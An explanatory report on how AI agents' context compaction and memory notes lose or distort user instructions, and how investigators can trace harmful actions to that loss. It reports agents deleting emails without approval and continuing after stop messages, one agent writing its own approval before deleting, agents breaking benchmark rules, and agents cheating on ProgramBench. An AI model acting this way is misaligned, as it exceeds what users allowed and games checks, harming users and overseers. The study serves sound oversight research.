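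Training of this kind could affect which instructions survive compaction. If task success is the only reward, a summariser isn't rewarded for keeping a rule that doesn't affect the score, such as a request to ask before deleting. Jiang and colleagues' extra reward does favour keeping such a rule, but only if losing it would have changed the model's behaviour before the next compaction. The paper doesn't test whether this happens with standing instructions, and a result from one small model is weak evidence about how the large commercial models learned to summarise.

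### Why a lost summary can't be recomputed

Unlike a truncation rule, a summariser usually produces a different text each time an investigator reruns it. The model picks each token at random from a probability distribution, so a rerun usually differs from the original after a few words, and every later token depends on that changed beginning.

If the original summary had 400 tokens and the model gave each one a probability of 0.99, the chance of generating exactly the same text again would be 0.99^400, or about 2%. At 0.9 per token, which is still fairly predictable, the chance would be about 1 in 2 quintillion. Always choosing the most likely token makes the output more stable, but it produces a typical summary of that conversation rather than the one the harness used.

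Regenerated summaries can still provide some evidence of what the agent saw. If an investigator runs the same summariser 100 times and all 100 summaries omit the rule, the original probably omitted it too. If 60 keep it and 40 don't, the investigator can't tell from the runs whether the agent's summary included it.

Even this estimate requires the original summariser. Providers retire models, and a newer model given the same prompt may keep different things. If a developer can choose the summariser, the agent's log may not name it. In Docker's harness, the setting can come from the agent, the model or the provider, in that order of priority, so an investigator may have to check all three. The investigator also needs the exact prompt, including any focus text. For a second or third compaction, they need the previous summary too, because it was part of the input.

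If no one saved a summary, no one can recover its exact text from the rest of the log, even if the harness kept every message the summary replaced. In some setups, the harness saves the summary but can't read it. For example, when Codex uses OpenAI's own models, OpenAI's server may return the summary in encrypted form (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Context Compaction*).

### Notes that last across sessions

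A summary normally serves the session it came from, while memory can carry information into other sessions. MemGPT, an early and influential memory design that Charles Packer and colleagues published in 2023, treats the context window like a computer's working memory and external storage like its disk. The model can call functions that move text between the two, so it helps decide what to save and what to bring back.

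Current agents mostly store memory in ordinary files. Anthropic describes memory as structured note-taking, in which the agent writes to storage outside the context, and recommends it alongside compaction and clearing. Claude Code's automatic memory keeps four kinds of notes: facts about the user, corrections and approved approaches, project information that isn't in the code, and pointers to outside resources. The agent decides what is worth saving, so some sessions leave no notes.

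Some harnesses prompt the agent to save notes before a compaction. When an Inspect agent has a memory tool, Inspect's summary strategy warns the model as the compaction threshold approaches, so it can save key decisions, discoveries, file paths and next steps. After the compaction, Inspect clears the saved content from the message history and keeps only metadata about what the agent saved. The context then shows that the agent saved a note, but the agent has to open the file to read it. A reconstruction of the context after the compaction would be wrong if it included the note's text, unless the agent had read the file again.

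Claude Code splits its notes into an index called MEMORY.md and separate topic files. At the start of every session, it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first. The agent reads topic files only when it decides it needs them. A warning on line 230 of the index would therefore be missing from the context when a session starts, although anyone who opens the file later can see it. If the index nears the limit, Claude Code reminds the agent to shorten it by merging entries or removing stale ones, and these edits can remove an entry that an earlier session relied on.

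When the agent reads a topic file with a tool, the session log records the call and its result, including the text the agent read. The index loads automatically, with no tool call to record. The interface may show that Claude Code "Recalled 2 memories", but that message doesn't include their wording. To know what the index contained at the start of the session, an investigator needs a saved request or a copy of the file from that moment.

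A subagent in Claude Code doesn't load the main conversation's notes unless it is a fork, which starts with a copy of the conversation so far. A subagent can also have its own memory in a separate directory. So finding a rule in the project's memory doesn't show that the subagent that carried out the harmful act had it.

### When a note changes after the agent reads it

Harnesses often edit notes in place, so the new version replaces the old. Claude Code records a "modified" time in notes that begin with a block of metadata, but this is only the time of the latest write. Claude Code stores the notes in the user's home directory by default, so a project's version history normally doesn't cover them.

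Suppose an agent is cleaning up a shared folder. At step 40, it reads a note in its memory directory saying that the 2023 invoices have a backup and the folder is safe to delete. Twenty minutes later, when the first agent is on step 60, an agent in the same user's second session on the project finds that the backup is incomplete and rewrites the note to warn against deleting the folder. Both sessions share one memory directory because Claude Code gives each repository a single directory on each machine. At step 75, the first agent deletes the folder.

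| Step of the first session | Time | Event | Note on disk | Note in the first agent's context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 14:00 | The agent reads the note | Safe to delete | Safe to delete |
| 60 | 14:20 | The second session rewrites the note | Do not delete | Safe to delete |
| 75 | 14:35 | The agent deletes the folder | Do not delete | Safe to delete |
| After the incident | 17:00 | An investigator copies the file | Do not delete | |

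The text in the agent's context gave it permission for the deletion, but the investigator finds a file containing a clear warning, last modified at 14:20, fifteen minutes before the deletion. The timestamp accurately shows when the file changed, but not when the agent last read it, so the agent can wrongly appear to have ignored the warning.

The investigator can correct the mistake from the session log if it still contains the result of the read at step 40. If not, the second session's log may help. If that session's agent replaced one passage of the note with another, and the log recorded both, the investigator can reverse the replacement and recover the old text. If the agent rewrote the whole file, the log may contain only the new version. Neither log would record a change the user made in a text editor. Claude Code also deletes old session transcripts after a set retention period but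 keeps the notes, so in an old case the altered note may be the only evidence left.

Compaction can bring the warning into the agent's context. Suppose the harness compacts the first session at step 65, and the summary records that the invoices are safe to delete. Claude Code then rereads recently modified files, which could include the note because another session has just changed it. The agent would then have both the old claim in the summary and the new warning in the reread file. Its deletion at step 75 would need a different explanation, because the warning was in its context.

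Claude Code also automatically adds a note, without any compaction, when a file the agent read earlier changes on disk, according to *How Claude Code works*. An investigator should therefore look for such a note between steps 60 and 75. If there was one, the agent had a reason to reopen the file, even if it still had only the old text.

The warning may also have been written after the deletion. Suppose the agent deletes the folder at step 50, learns from the user that the backup was incomplete, and adds the warning to its own note at step 60. An investigator who sees that the file was modified after the deletion can rule out that the agent ignored this warning. But the file still doesn't show what the agent had read at step 40.

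## What summaries leave out and what they get wrong

If nobody saved a compaction summary, an investigator can only estimate how likely it was to contain a particular rule. In 2026, two research groups measured how many of the user's instructions survived in summaries of long sessions. One reports an average of 17% and the other 81%, so neither figure is much use without the conditions under which it was measured. Summaries can also present a plan or a result that nothing in the session supports.

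### Instructions planted in long sessions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues built a set of tests called CONPACT after an agent in their inbox experiment deleted emails without approval following a compaction (*Lost in Context Compaction*, 2026). The tests use 15 standing instructions. Some limit what the system may do or disclose (draft emails but don't send them, keep the user's phone number out of files). Others govern how it works (search the web before answering), which of several good answers it picks (use metric units) or how it formats replies (use only bullet points).

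Wang and colleagues added each instruction to 50 long sessions in each of three settings (chat, tool use and research), which gives 750 cases per setting for most compaction methods. Each chat session joins about 128 real ChatGPT conversations on similar topics. Each tool-use session joins about seven recordings of an agent called Hermes, and each research session is a single recording of an agent working on one question. All the sessions are about 100,000 tokens long. By default, the instruction appears once, at the end of the user's first message, and begins with "For the rest of this session".

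After each compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether a reader could still recover the instruction from the shortened text, even if it was reworded. A human annotator who hadn't seen its verdicts agreed on all 50 sampled cases.

The table gives the share of instructions that survived. The last column comes from a separate test on 126 instructions that people wrote in GitHub issues, in sessions where coding agents worked on those issues. "Pi" is the summary prompt that OpenClaw uses.

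| Compaction method | Tool use (%) | Research (%) | Chat (%) | GitHub issues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.5 |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes individual tokens | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 22.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 | 21.4 |
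| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 | – |

GPT-5.4-mini worked on sessions of 220,000 tokens, with at most 300 cases per setting, so its rows aren't strictly comparable with the others.

The reported average of 17% matches the plain mean of the 24 figures in the first three columns. It includes two methods that involve no summary and kept almost nothing. The four combinations of open-weight model and prompt average 9%, and GPT-5.4-mini averages 50%, so 17% describes none of these systems well.

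The Pi prompt has a fixed heading for constraints and preferences, while the Anthropic prompt calls for the state of the work, next steps and lessons learned but doesn't mention constraints. With the Pi prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the instructions in the research sessions but only 6.7% in the chats, where the Anthropic prompt did better. So a heading for constraints doesn't guarantee that the summariser finds them. In a chat session it has to pick an instruction out of an average of 257 user messages, many about something else.

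In the GitHub test, keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5% of the instructions, even though people had written them at the start. Wang and colleagues observed that agents sometimes restated a constraint while they worked, which put it back among the recent messages. An investigator should look for such restatements in the log, because a restated rule can survive after the original message is cut.

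### What helps an instruction survive

Summaries of short sessions lose less. When Wang and colleagues cut the tool-use sessions to 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90%. Summaries of longer sessions had to cover far more material in almost the same space. In that setting, gpt-oss-120b with the Anthropic prompt wrote an average of 672 tokens about a 10,000-token session and 857 about one ten times as long.

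An instruction's position in the conversation also affects whether the summary keeps it. With the Pi prompt in the tool-use sessions, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of the instructions from the first user message, 57% from the middle one and 80% from the last. Halving the length of the sessions raised the first two figures to 59% and 70% but barely changed the last, at 81%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to distance from the request to summarise, which comes after the conversation. CONPACT tests one compaction at a time. If distance is the cause, a rule that survives the first compaction may be at greater risk in the second, because it then sits in the old summary, far from the new request.

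Users can make a summary somewhat more likely to keep an instruction by repeating it. In the chat sessions, most of the gain came within the first ten repetitions, and little came after about 30. Emphasis also helped. With the Anthropic prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 9.1% of plainly worded instructions in the tool-use sessions. Adding "For the rest of this session" raised that to 18.5%, adding "This is an important constraint:" raised it to 22.0%, and adding both raised it to 24.1%. Rules about how to work were generally kept least often.

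The harness can do more than the user to preserve constraints. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence to the Anthropic prompt telling the summariser to preserve every lasting constraint, retention in the chat sessions rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Retention rose above 90% in all three settings when, instead of relying on the summary, they had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and copy any lasting instruction into a separate list, which the harness attached after the summary. Reading the user messages took at most 13 seconds per 100,000-token session.

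The list restates each rule in one sentence and includes a short quotation from the user's message, which would also help an investigator. But the extractor processes only the user's messages, so it would miss a rule in a policy document that the agent opened with a tool. It is also instructed to discard uncertain cases, and the retention score doesn't fall when it lists a rule that the user never meant to last.

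### Good scores with missing rules

An agent can lose its rules and still do well on its task. Salle and colleagues made OpenCode compact at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The two GPT models averaged 15 and 28 compactions per run at the lowest threshold, while no model averaged more than about two at the highest. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 changed little. GPT-5.3-Codex was more sensitive, scoring 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more.

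These results come from a few tasks per benchmark, with two runs per task and setting, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Results on PostTrainBench, where agents train a small language model, were too variable to support a conclusion.

Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores to the benchmarks, in which the goal never changes, no user intervenes, and the agent's progress is in files that it can reread. Saving a full copy of the old context to a file and giving its location in the summary did not improve scores over an ordinary summary. For GPT-5.3-Codex on PaperBench, the score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

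Rules don't leave the same trace on disk. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program that it can run without seeing the source code. The first user message contains three anti-cheating rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. OpenCode's summary replaces that message, so the model still has a rule only if the summary restates it. Claude Sonnet 5 checked every summary for each rule. A human who labelled 110 summaries mostly agreed with it, and where they differed, the model had usually been more lenient.

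| Model writing the summary | Summaries with all three rules | Summaries with none of them | Rules missing, out of three (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57% | 0% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10% | 25% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1% | 80% | 2.73 |

All three models had the same prompt, which asked for "constraints, or preferences that should persist", but whether a rule survived depended heavily on which model wrote the summary. Averaged over the models, the first summary in a run left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Salle and colleagues attribute the rise to losses that compound from one summary to the next. The mix of models may also explain part of it, because Claude Opus 4.6 compacted far less often than the GPT models, so the late summaries come mostly from the models that drop the most rules.

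### Instructions in real coding sessions

To study sessions that a user steers, Salle and colleagues took 44 Claude Code sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions. Claude Sonnet 5 extracted 269 constraints that users had stated and that still applied when the harness compacted the session, then checked whether the next summary preserved each one. The summaries preserved 81%.

The summaries kept what the user wanted built much more often than rules for how the agent should behave. They lost about 6% of feature requirements (6 of 96), against 36% of process instructions (14 of 39) and 37% of scope exclusions, which are rules such as "don't touch this file". A second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%. It also found that feature requirements survived best, but the samples are too small to tell whether process instructions or exclusions are lost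 more often.

Salle and colleagues suggest that summarisers drop prohibitions because they keep what the agent needs to continue, and it can continue without them. If a summary leaves out a requested feature, the gap also tends to show up in the code or the plan, where the agent may notice it. But the files don't show that the user asked the agent to stop for review after each phase.

### Why the averages are 17% and 81%

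Some of the gap comes from the different summarisers. CONPACT mostly used open-weight models, while Claude Code wrote the SWE-chat summaries. Changing only the model made a large difference in ProgramBench, and changing only the prompt took GPT-5.4-mini from 26% to 98% in the research sessions.

The instructions also differ in how they relate to the work. CONPACT states a rule once, at the start, and follows it with some 100,000 tokens of material that the rule did not influence. Users in the SWE-chat sessions gave instructions about their current work at various points, and the agent's later messages could repeat them. More than a third of the 269 constraints were feature requirements, the category preserved most often. Without them, the share preserved would be about 74%.

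The GitHub test in CONPACT is closer to SWE-chat because people wrote its instructions for real coding work, but no method kept more than 28.6% of them. One reason may be that Wang and colleagues searched for candidate instructions by keyword, and 89 of the 126 came from paragraphs containing words such as "don't" or "never". Prohibitions are among the instructions the SWE-chat summaries lost most often.

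Finally, the judges applied different standards. CONPACT's prompt tells the judge to be strict and reject a vague resemblance, while the SWE-chat prompt lets the judge accept a constraint that the summary "states or clearly implies". A rule that the summary softened could fail under CONPACT's prompt and pass under SWE-chat's.

Neither group varied these factors one at a time across both sets of sessions, so nobody knows how much each contributes. An investigator is better off using the result from the most similar case than either average. For a prohibition in a Claude Code session, the loss of about 37% is more relevant, though it comes from a small sample. If an open-weight model summarised a long chat and the rule appeared only in the first message, the summary probably omitted it.

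### What a bounded summary can't preserve

A better summariser would lose fewer rules, but no summariser can keep everything. Tirmazi and colleagues prove this by treating compaction as a problem in communication theory. The summariser is a sender that sees the whole conversation and sends one message of limited length to a receiver, the model that continues the work. The receiver must then answer a question the sender couldn't foresee, using only that message. The shortest summary that answers a given set of questions within a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that would let the receiver do so, so known limits on such messages also apply to summaries.

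Their example is an agent that records which third-party packages a project uses and later has to say whether any of them appears on a list of vulnerable packages. The list might name any single package, so the summary must give the right answer for every possible one. If two different sets of packages led to the same summary, some package would belong to one set and not the other. The model would answer the same way in both cases and be wrong in one. Each possible set therefore needs its own summary. For *N* packages with names of *m* bits, the summary needs at least this many bits:

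$$\log_2\binom{2^m}{N} \ge N(m - \log_2 N)$$

Even a perfect summary of 200 packages with 64-bit names would take about 11,300 bits, only about an eighth less than the 12,800 bits a plain list takes.

Tolerating some errors is of limited help. If the model wrongly recognised 1% of the packages that the project doesn't use, a list of 300 such packages would produce at least one false alarm about 95% of the time.

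The proof covers a single compaction and questions chosen without seeing the summary. Its lower limits on summary length apply to any summariser, but a language model may not be able to reach a length that is possible in theory. Tirmazi and colleagues also prove that writing new text can take less space than keeping selected items. For a set of 1,024 possible items, a summary can use one bit per item, 1,024 bits in total, to record which ones were present. A method that can only keep or drop whole items needs 10,240 bits to do the same without error.

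In one test of a deployed system, Anthropic's compaction service, running Claude Opus 4.8, summarized a list of 15,000 web addresses. It was told that the summary would be used only to answer whether a given address had been on the list. In three runs of 200 questions each, half of them about addresses on the list, the model got 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% wrong from the summary, no better than guessing. With the full list in its context, it got 2% wrong. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for checking whether an item is in a set, would have got about a third wrong in the same space.

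The summaries described the list in general terms, as a mixture of phishing links, well-known sites and Canadian topics, and included a plan to guess from those patterns. In one run, the model failed to recognize 97% of the addresses on the list. In another, it wrongly identified 48% of the addresses not on the list as ones it had seen. Tirmazi and colleagues tested only one service on one kind of question, but an agent with a long list of protected files or customers not to contact could face the same problem. It might know that the list existed and what kind of entries it held, but have to guess whether a particular file or customer was on it.

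Summaries can lose fine detail even from shorter material. *Facts as First Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) argues that they drop exact numbers, edge cases and exceptions first and keep the general pattern. A summary could shorten "Clear the shared folder except for the audit files" to "clear the shared folder", leaving the agent with an instruction to delete the files the user wanted to protect.

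Summaries don't have to lose standing instructions. "Ask before deleting anything" takes only a few tokens, and the summaries that models wrote in CONPACT averaged several hundred, so they had room for the rule. The separate list of instructions shows that a harness can keep it.

### Results and plans that the session doesn't support

*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* describes an error about what counted as finished. On 11 July 2026, a timeout killed a script that was sending a series of queries to an outside service. The first two queries, A1 and A2, had succeeded, and their results had appeared in the terminal. Claude Code's summary listed both as completed, with specific values. A new session, running Claude Opus 4.6 instead of 4.7, accepted them as confirmed, and so did a separate chat in which the user mentioned them.

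The output file contained only 11 failed attempts. It is unclear from the account which run wrote them, since the killed script hadn't yet saved its results. The summariser took its values from the screen, but treated them as saved results and left out that the script had ended abnormally. An investigator can catch this kind of error by checking the logged exit code of the command behind each result in a summary. Here the code was 143, which means that something had terminated the process.

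Beyond that, the evidence is thin, as it comes from one heavy user and one main incident in one configuration. The paper describes three similar failures from the same two days: a database synchronisation that had silently failed for twenty days, a lookup function that nobody had run, and an outdated file listing. In all three, the model relied on what was in its context, but the descriptions don't show that a summary caused the failure. The paper gives steps for reproducing the main failure but doesn't report how often it happens.

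Min and Chen (2026) report a larger count in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna three times on each of 90 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, using OpenClaw's summary prompt. The runs produced 667 summaries with 26,881 entries. A model called Jev then judged whether each entry contained information from a tool result or from the previous summary.

| Part of the summary | Entries | Without such a source (%) |
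|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4 |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1 |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0 |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7 |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1 |
| All | 26,881 | 17.9 |

An entry without a source may still be true. The user's original task doesn't count as a source, so a pending request that restates it correctly can still appear in the last column. Jev also tends to err towards "unsupported", and Min and Chen treat the percentages as upper bounds. The contrast between the rows is more informative. The summariser mostly copied identifiers from the session but had to work out the to-dos itself.

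Of 29 summary prompts that Min and Chen collected from widely used agents, 21 include a request for decisions or next steps. Only about a fifth of the unsupported decisions and to-dos reappeared in the next summary, but each new summary contained about four of them, whether it was the first in the session or a later one. An investigator who finds one summary accurate therefore can't infer much about the accuracy of the next.

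Min and Chen also traced failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. They set aside nine runs on a faulty task, which left 35. In 29 of these, the failing action carried out a specific entry in the summary. Of those entries, 22 had no support in any tool result, and three more contradicted a tool result. In one task, the user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". In the summary, this became a to-do to send the friend the movie list, and the agent sent every title in the user's note, including ones the friend hadn't asked for.

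The 35 runs come from only ten scenarios, and Min and Chen looked only at failures, so the count doesn't show how often an agent followed an unsupported entry and still succeeded. They also tested a filter that deletes entries without a source before the model sees the summary. Across two benchmarks and two models, it raised the share of tasks the agent solved in all three runs by 2.1% to 8.9%. That is a modest gain if unsupported entries caused most of the failures. Either the filter missed many of those entries, or some of the runs would have failed anyway.

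## Whether a lost instruction caused the action

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted that her OpenClaw agent had begun deleting her email although she had told it to confirm before acting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. She wrote that the size of her inbox triggered a compaction, and that "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction" (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026).

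Her explanation is plausible, since summaries often omit rules of this kind. But even if the rule was missing from the context, its absence may not have caused the action, because the agent might have done the same thing with the rule there.

### What is known about the deleted inbox

Yue had asked the agent to check this inbox "too" and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". In replies that appear in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she explained that the same workflow had worked for weeks on a toy inbox. Beforehand, she had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's instruction files. She thought she might have missed one and said she hadn't figured that part out yet, so she did not rule out a second cause.

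Her screenshot shows that she asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then sent three messages over the next three minutes telling it to stop. The agent kept running commands, one of which it had annotated "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for emails on its "keep list". According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the agent replied "Yes, I remember. And I violated it" when she asked, after killing the processes, whether it remembered her instruction.

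| Claim | Public evidence | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Yue told the agent to wait for approval | Her posts | The session log |
| The harness compacted the session before the deletions | Her posts | A boundary record |
| The summary omitted her instruction | Her posts | The text of the summary |
| The agent went on after she told it to stop | A screenshot | The screenshot is enough |
| The stop messages reached the model | None | The requests the harness sent after 6:00 pm |

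No published record contains the summary. In *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok*, TechCrunch notes that it could not independently verify what happened to the inbox. Other accounts add little confirmation because they start from the same posts. Fortune (2026) quoted Yue's first post, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* has "reportedly" in its title. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), has an AI-generated description in which the agent ignored a safety rule, with no mention of compaction. That is a different failure from the one Yue described, because an agent can only ignore a rule that is in its context.

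Yue's stop messages also complicate her explanation. They were new, so a compaction that dropped her first instruction would not explain why the agent carried on after 6:01. The messages may not have reached the model while it was working, or they may have reached it and the model continued anyway. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that some readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop". None of her messages consisted of that word alone.

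### The argument in steps

The usual explanation of such a case runs as follows:

1. The user gave the agent a rule, and the rule still applied when the agent acted.
2. The agent obeyed the rule while it was in the context.
3. A compaction removed the rule from the context.
4. The agent then broke the rule.
5. Therefore, the removal caused the breach.

The fifth statement can be false even if the first four are true. Those four give the order of events, but a causal claim also requires that the agent would not have acted as it did if the rule had still been in the context and everything else had been the same. Statement 2 describes the same agent with the rule present, but it doesn't establish this because other things had changed by the time the agent broke the rule. For instance, the agent had read several hundred more emails and was working from a summary that may have altered more than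 the rule.

In Yue's case, statement 1 is well supported, though it is not certain what else the agent's instructions contained. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent was already archiving old email from other accounts when she added this inbox. If she had approved those actions, a summary that merged the two jobs could have carried the approval over to the new inbox. TechCrunch suggested that the agent may have gone back to its instructions for the toy inbox. In both versions, the older text that survived matters as well as the loss of her last instruction.

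The evidence for statement 2 comes from other, smaller jobs in the toy inbox. Obedience there doesn't prove that the rule held the agent back, because an agent asked for suggestions may only make suggestions even without the rule. Statement 3 depends on the missing summary. The screenshot directly supports only statement 4.

### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues based an experiment on Yue's case. Their agent ran gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and had access to a mailbox of 460 emails, mostly from the Enron archive, totalling about 157,000 tokens. They asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The agent had a working delete tool and no separate approval step, so the instruction was the only safeguard against unauthorised deletions. The harness compacted the conversation once, when it passed 100,000 tokens,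 using OpenClaw's summary prompt. After that, a script sent messages such as "Keep going." and never authorised a deletion.

No agent deleted anything before the compaction, but agents deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. In a second version, where the first message after the compaction repeated the rule, agents did so in 13 of 100.

The summary had dropped the rule in 75 of the 100 sessions, and 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions were among those 75.

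| Summary | Sessions | Sessions with a deletion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost the rule | 75 | 28 | 37.3% |
| Kept the rule | 25 | 2 | 8.0% |

If the 75 sessions without the rule had gone like the 25 with it, 8% of them would have had a deletion, which is 6 sessions. The other 22 are the excess that goes with losing the rule. As a share of the deletions in that group:

$$\frac{p_{\text{lost}} - p_{\text{kept}}}{p_{\text{lost}}} = \frac{0.373 - 0.080}{0.373} \approx 0.79$$

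So losing the rule caused about 79% of those deletions, provided that the two groups of sessions were otherwise alike in everything that affects deletion. If losing the rule also prevented some deletions, 79% is a minimum.

It is doubtful that the groups were alike. In a session that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the summary left out the rule and also turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional and spam emails. An agent continuing from that summary had no prohibition and something close to an order to delete. The 22 extra sessions are therefore better evidence of the effect of bad summaries than of the effect of omitting the rule.

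The sessions were also less separate than the number 100 suggests. Wang and colleagues ran 20 sessions up to the compaction, then continued each one five times from the same summary, with a different phrase each time. The 25 sessions that kept the rule therefore probably came from only 5 summaries, and the "0 of 100" before compaction comes from 20 distinct runs. How much this matters depends on how alike the five continuations of one summary are. If ρ measures that likeness, from 0 for unrelated outcomes to 1 for identical ones, the 100 sessions are worth

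$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{100}{1 + 4\rho}$$

independent sessions, which is somewhere between 20 and 100. With no deletions in 20 independent runs, the true rate before compaction could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), whereas 100 independent runs would have put the limit at 3%.

The 8% figure is also uncertain. Even if the 25 sessions were independent, two deletions would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 26%. At 26%, the share attributable to the loss would drop from 79% to 30%.

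The version with the repeated rule gives a cleaner comparison because it added only the rule and kept the same 20 summaries, mailboxes and continuation phrases. Repeating the rule prevented a net 17 of the 30 deletions, or 57%. The first calculation, applied to all 30, gives 22, or 73%. Some of the difference may be due to chance, and a rule in the latest user message may work differently from one inside a summary. The summaries also still described the task as deletion, which may be why the repeated rule didn't stop every agent.

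In the 13 remaining sessions, the agents had the rule in the message they were answering. One agent wrote its own statement resembling an approval and then deleted an email. Another asked for confirmation but called the delete tool in the same reply, and eventually deleted eight emails.

### Removing and restoring the rule in one summary

A stronger test changes the rule and nothing else in the text. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) does this with a benchmark called ConstraintRot. Each scenario gives the agent a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then a series of harmless tasks, and finally a request that the agent can fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program checks the agent's last tool call for the forbidden effect, so no model has to judge whether the agent broke the rule. The benchmark never executes the tool calls.

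Chen ran nine such tasks on seven models, with 189 runs for each condition:

| What the agent had in its context | Runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| No rule at any point | 47% |
| The rule, with the full conversation | 0% |
| A summary of the conversation | 30% |
| A summary, with the rule reinserted word for word | 0% |

In the first row, the models had no rule and did the forbidden thing slightly less than half the time, so in many runs losing the rule would have made no difference. Compaction raised breaches by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for things the models tend to refuse anyway. It did not increase disclosures of a customer's social security number. An investigator therefore needs to know what the model does without the rule.

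For five of the models, Chen also had another model judge whether each summary still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where it had survived and in 38% of the 315 where it hadn't. In some of these runs, the agent had read text meant to bias the summary, and an investigator should consider that possibility whenever a rule has disappeared. When three other models re-scored a subset of the summaries, they agreed with one another only 62% to 83% of the time, and one of them classed every summary as having dropped the rule. By the majority verdict, agents still broke the rule in 0% of the runs where it had survived and 40% of those where it hadn't.

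This comparison has the same weakness as the 28 of 75 figure, because nobody randomised which rules survived. Summarisers that keep rules more often may also describe the task more carefully.

Chen's experiment on Zhipu's model GLM-5.1 avoids the problem. The agent broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it, and in 0% when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. Since the two summaries differed only in the rule, its absence must account for the difference. The agent also never broke the rule when it had the whole uncompacted conversation, but that conversation was only 5,900 tokens long, so this is weak evidence about sessions of several hundred thousand tokens.

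Chen also varied where the rule was stored. Compaction didn't raise the breach rate when the rule was in the system message, which the harness kept out of the summary. The rate rose by 50 points when the rule was a user instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry, and 33 when it was a tool result. The rule's wording was the same throughout, so the difference was whether a summariser could drop it.

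To find out whether the fault lay with the model that wrote the summary or the one that acted on it, Chen paired three models in every combination, with 15 runs for each pair:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Both the summariser and the agent affect the breach rate, although Chen attributes the breaches to the summariser alone. The summariser matters more, since the breach rate averaged over the agents is 60% with DeepSeek's summaries and 9% with GLM's. But given DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule in 93% of runs and Claude in 33%. Each cell has only 15 runs, so the smaller differences could be chance, but a gap that large probably isn't. If a developer used one model for summaries and another for the work, an explanation of the action should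 include both.

Restoring the rule brought breaches down to 0% in ConstraintRot but only to 13% in the inbox experiment. One likely reason is that ConstraintRot gives the agent a single decision, while the inbox sessions could run for hundreds of steps and counted as failures if the agent deleted one email. An agent with a 0.3% chance of breaking the rule at each step would break it in about 14% of 50-step sessions. The models also differed, since Chen didn't test gpt-oss-120b.

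### Breaches without a loss, and losses without a breach

An agent sometimes breaks a rule before compaction removes it. Salle and colleagues studied cheating in ProgramBench, the benchmark whose three anti-cheating rules often vanished from the summaries. The agents began cheating before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they started. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may even cause the omission, because an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to restate it in its summary.

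If so, a log could contain a rule at the start, a summary without it and a breach afterwards, and someone who read only the last part would get cause and effect backwards. Finding when the first forbidden act happened guards against this. In Yue's case, that would mean finding the first delete command and checking whether it came before or after the compaction. The first forbidden act, such as a command that builds a list of emails to trash, may be less obvious than the harmful one.

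Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is a second counterexample. It compacted its context about once per run or less, so few or no summaries could have dropped the rules in its first message. Yet most of its runs contained attempts to cheat, which is why Salle and colleagues left it out of their main ProgramBench results.

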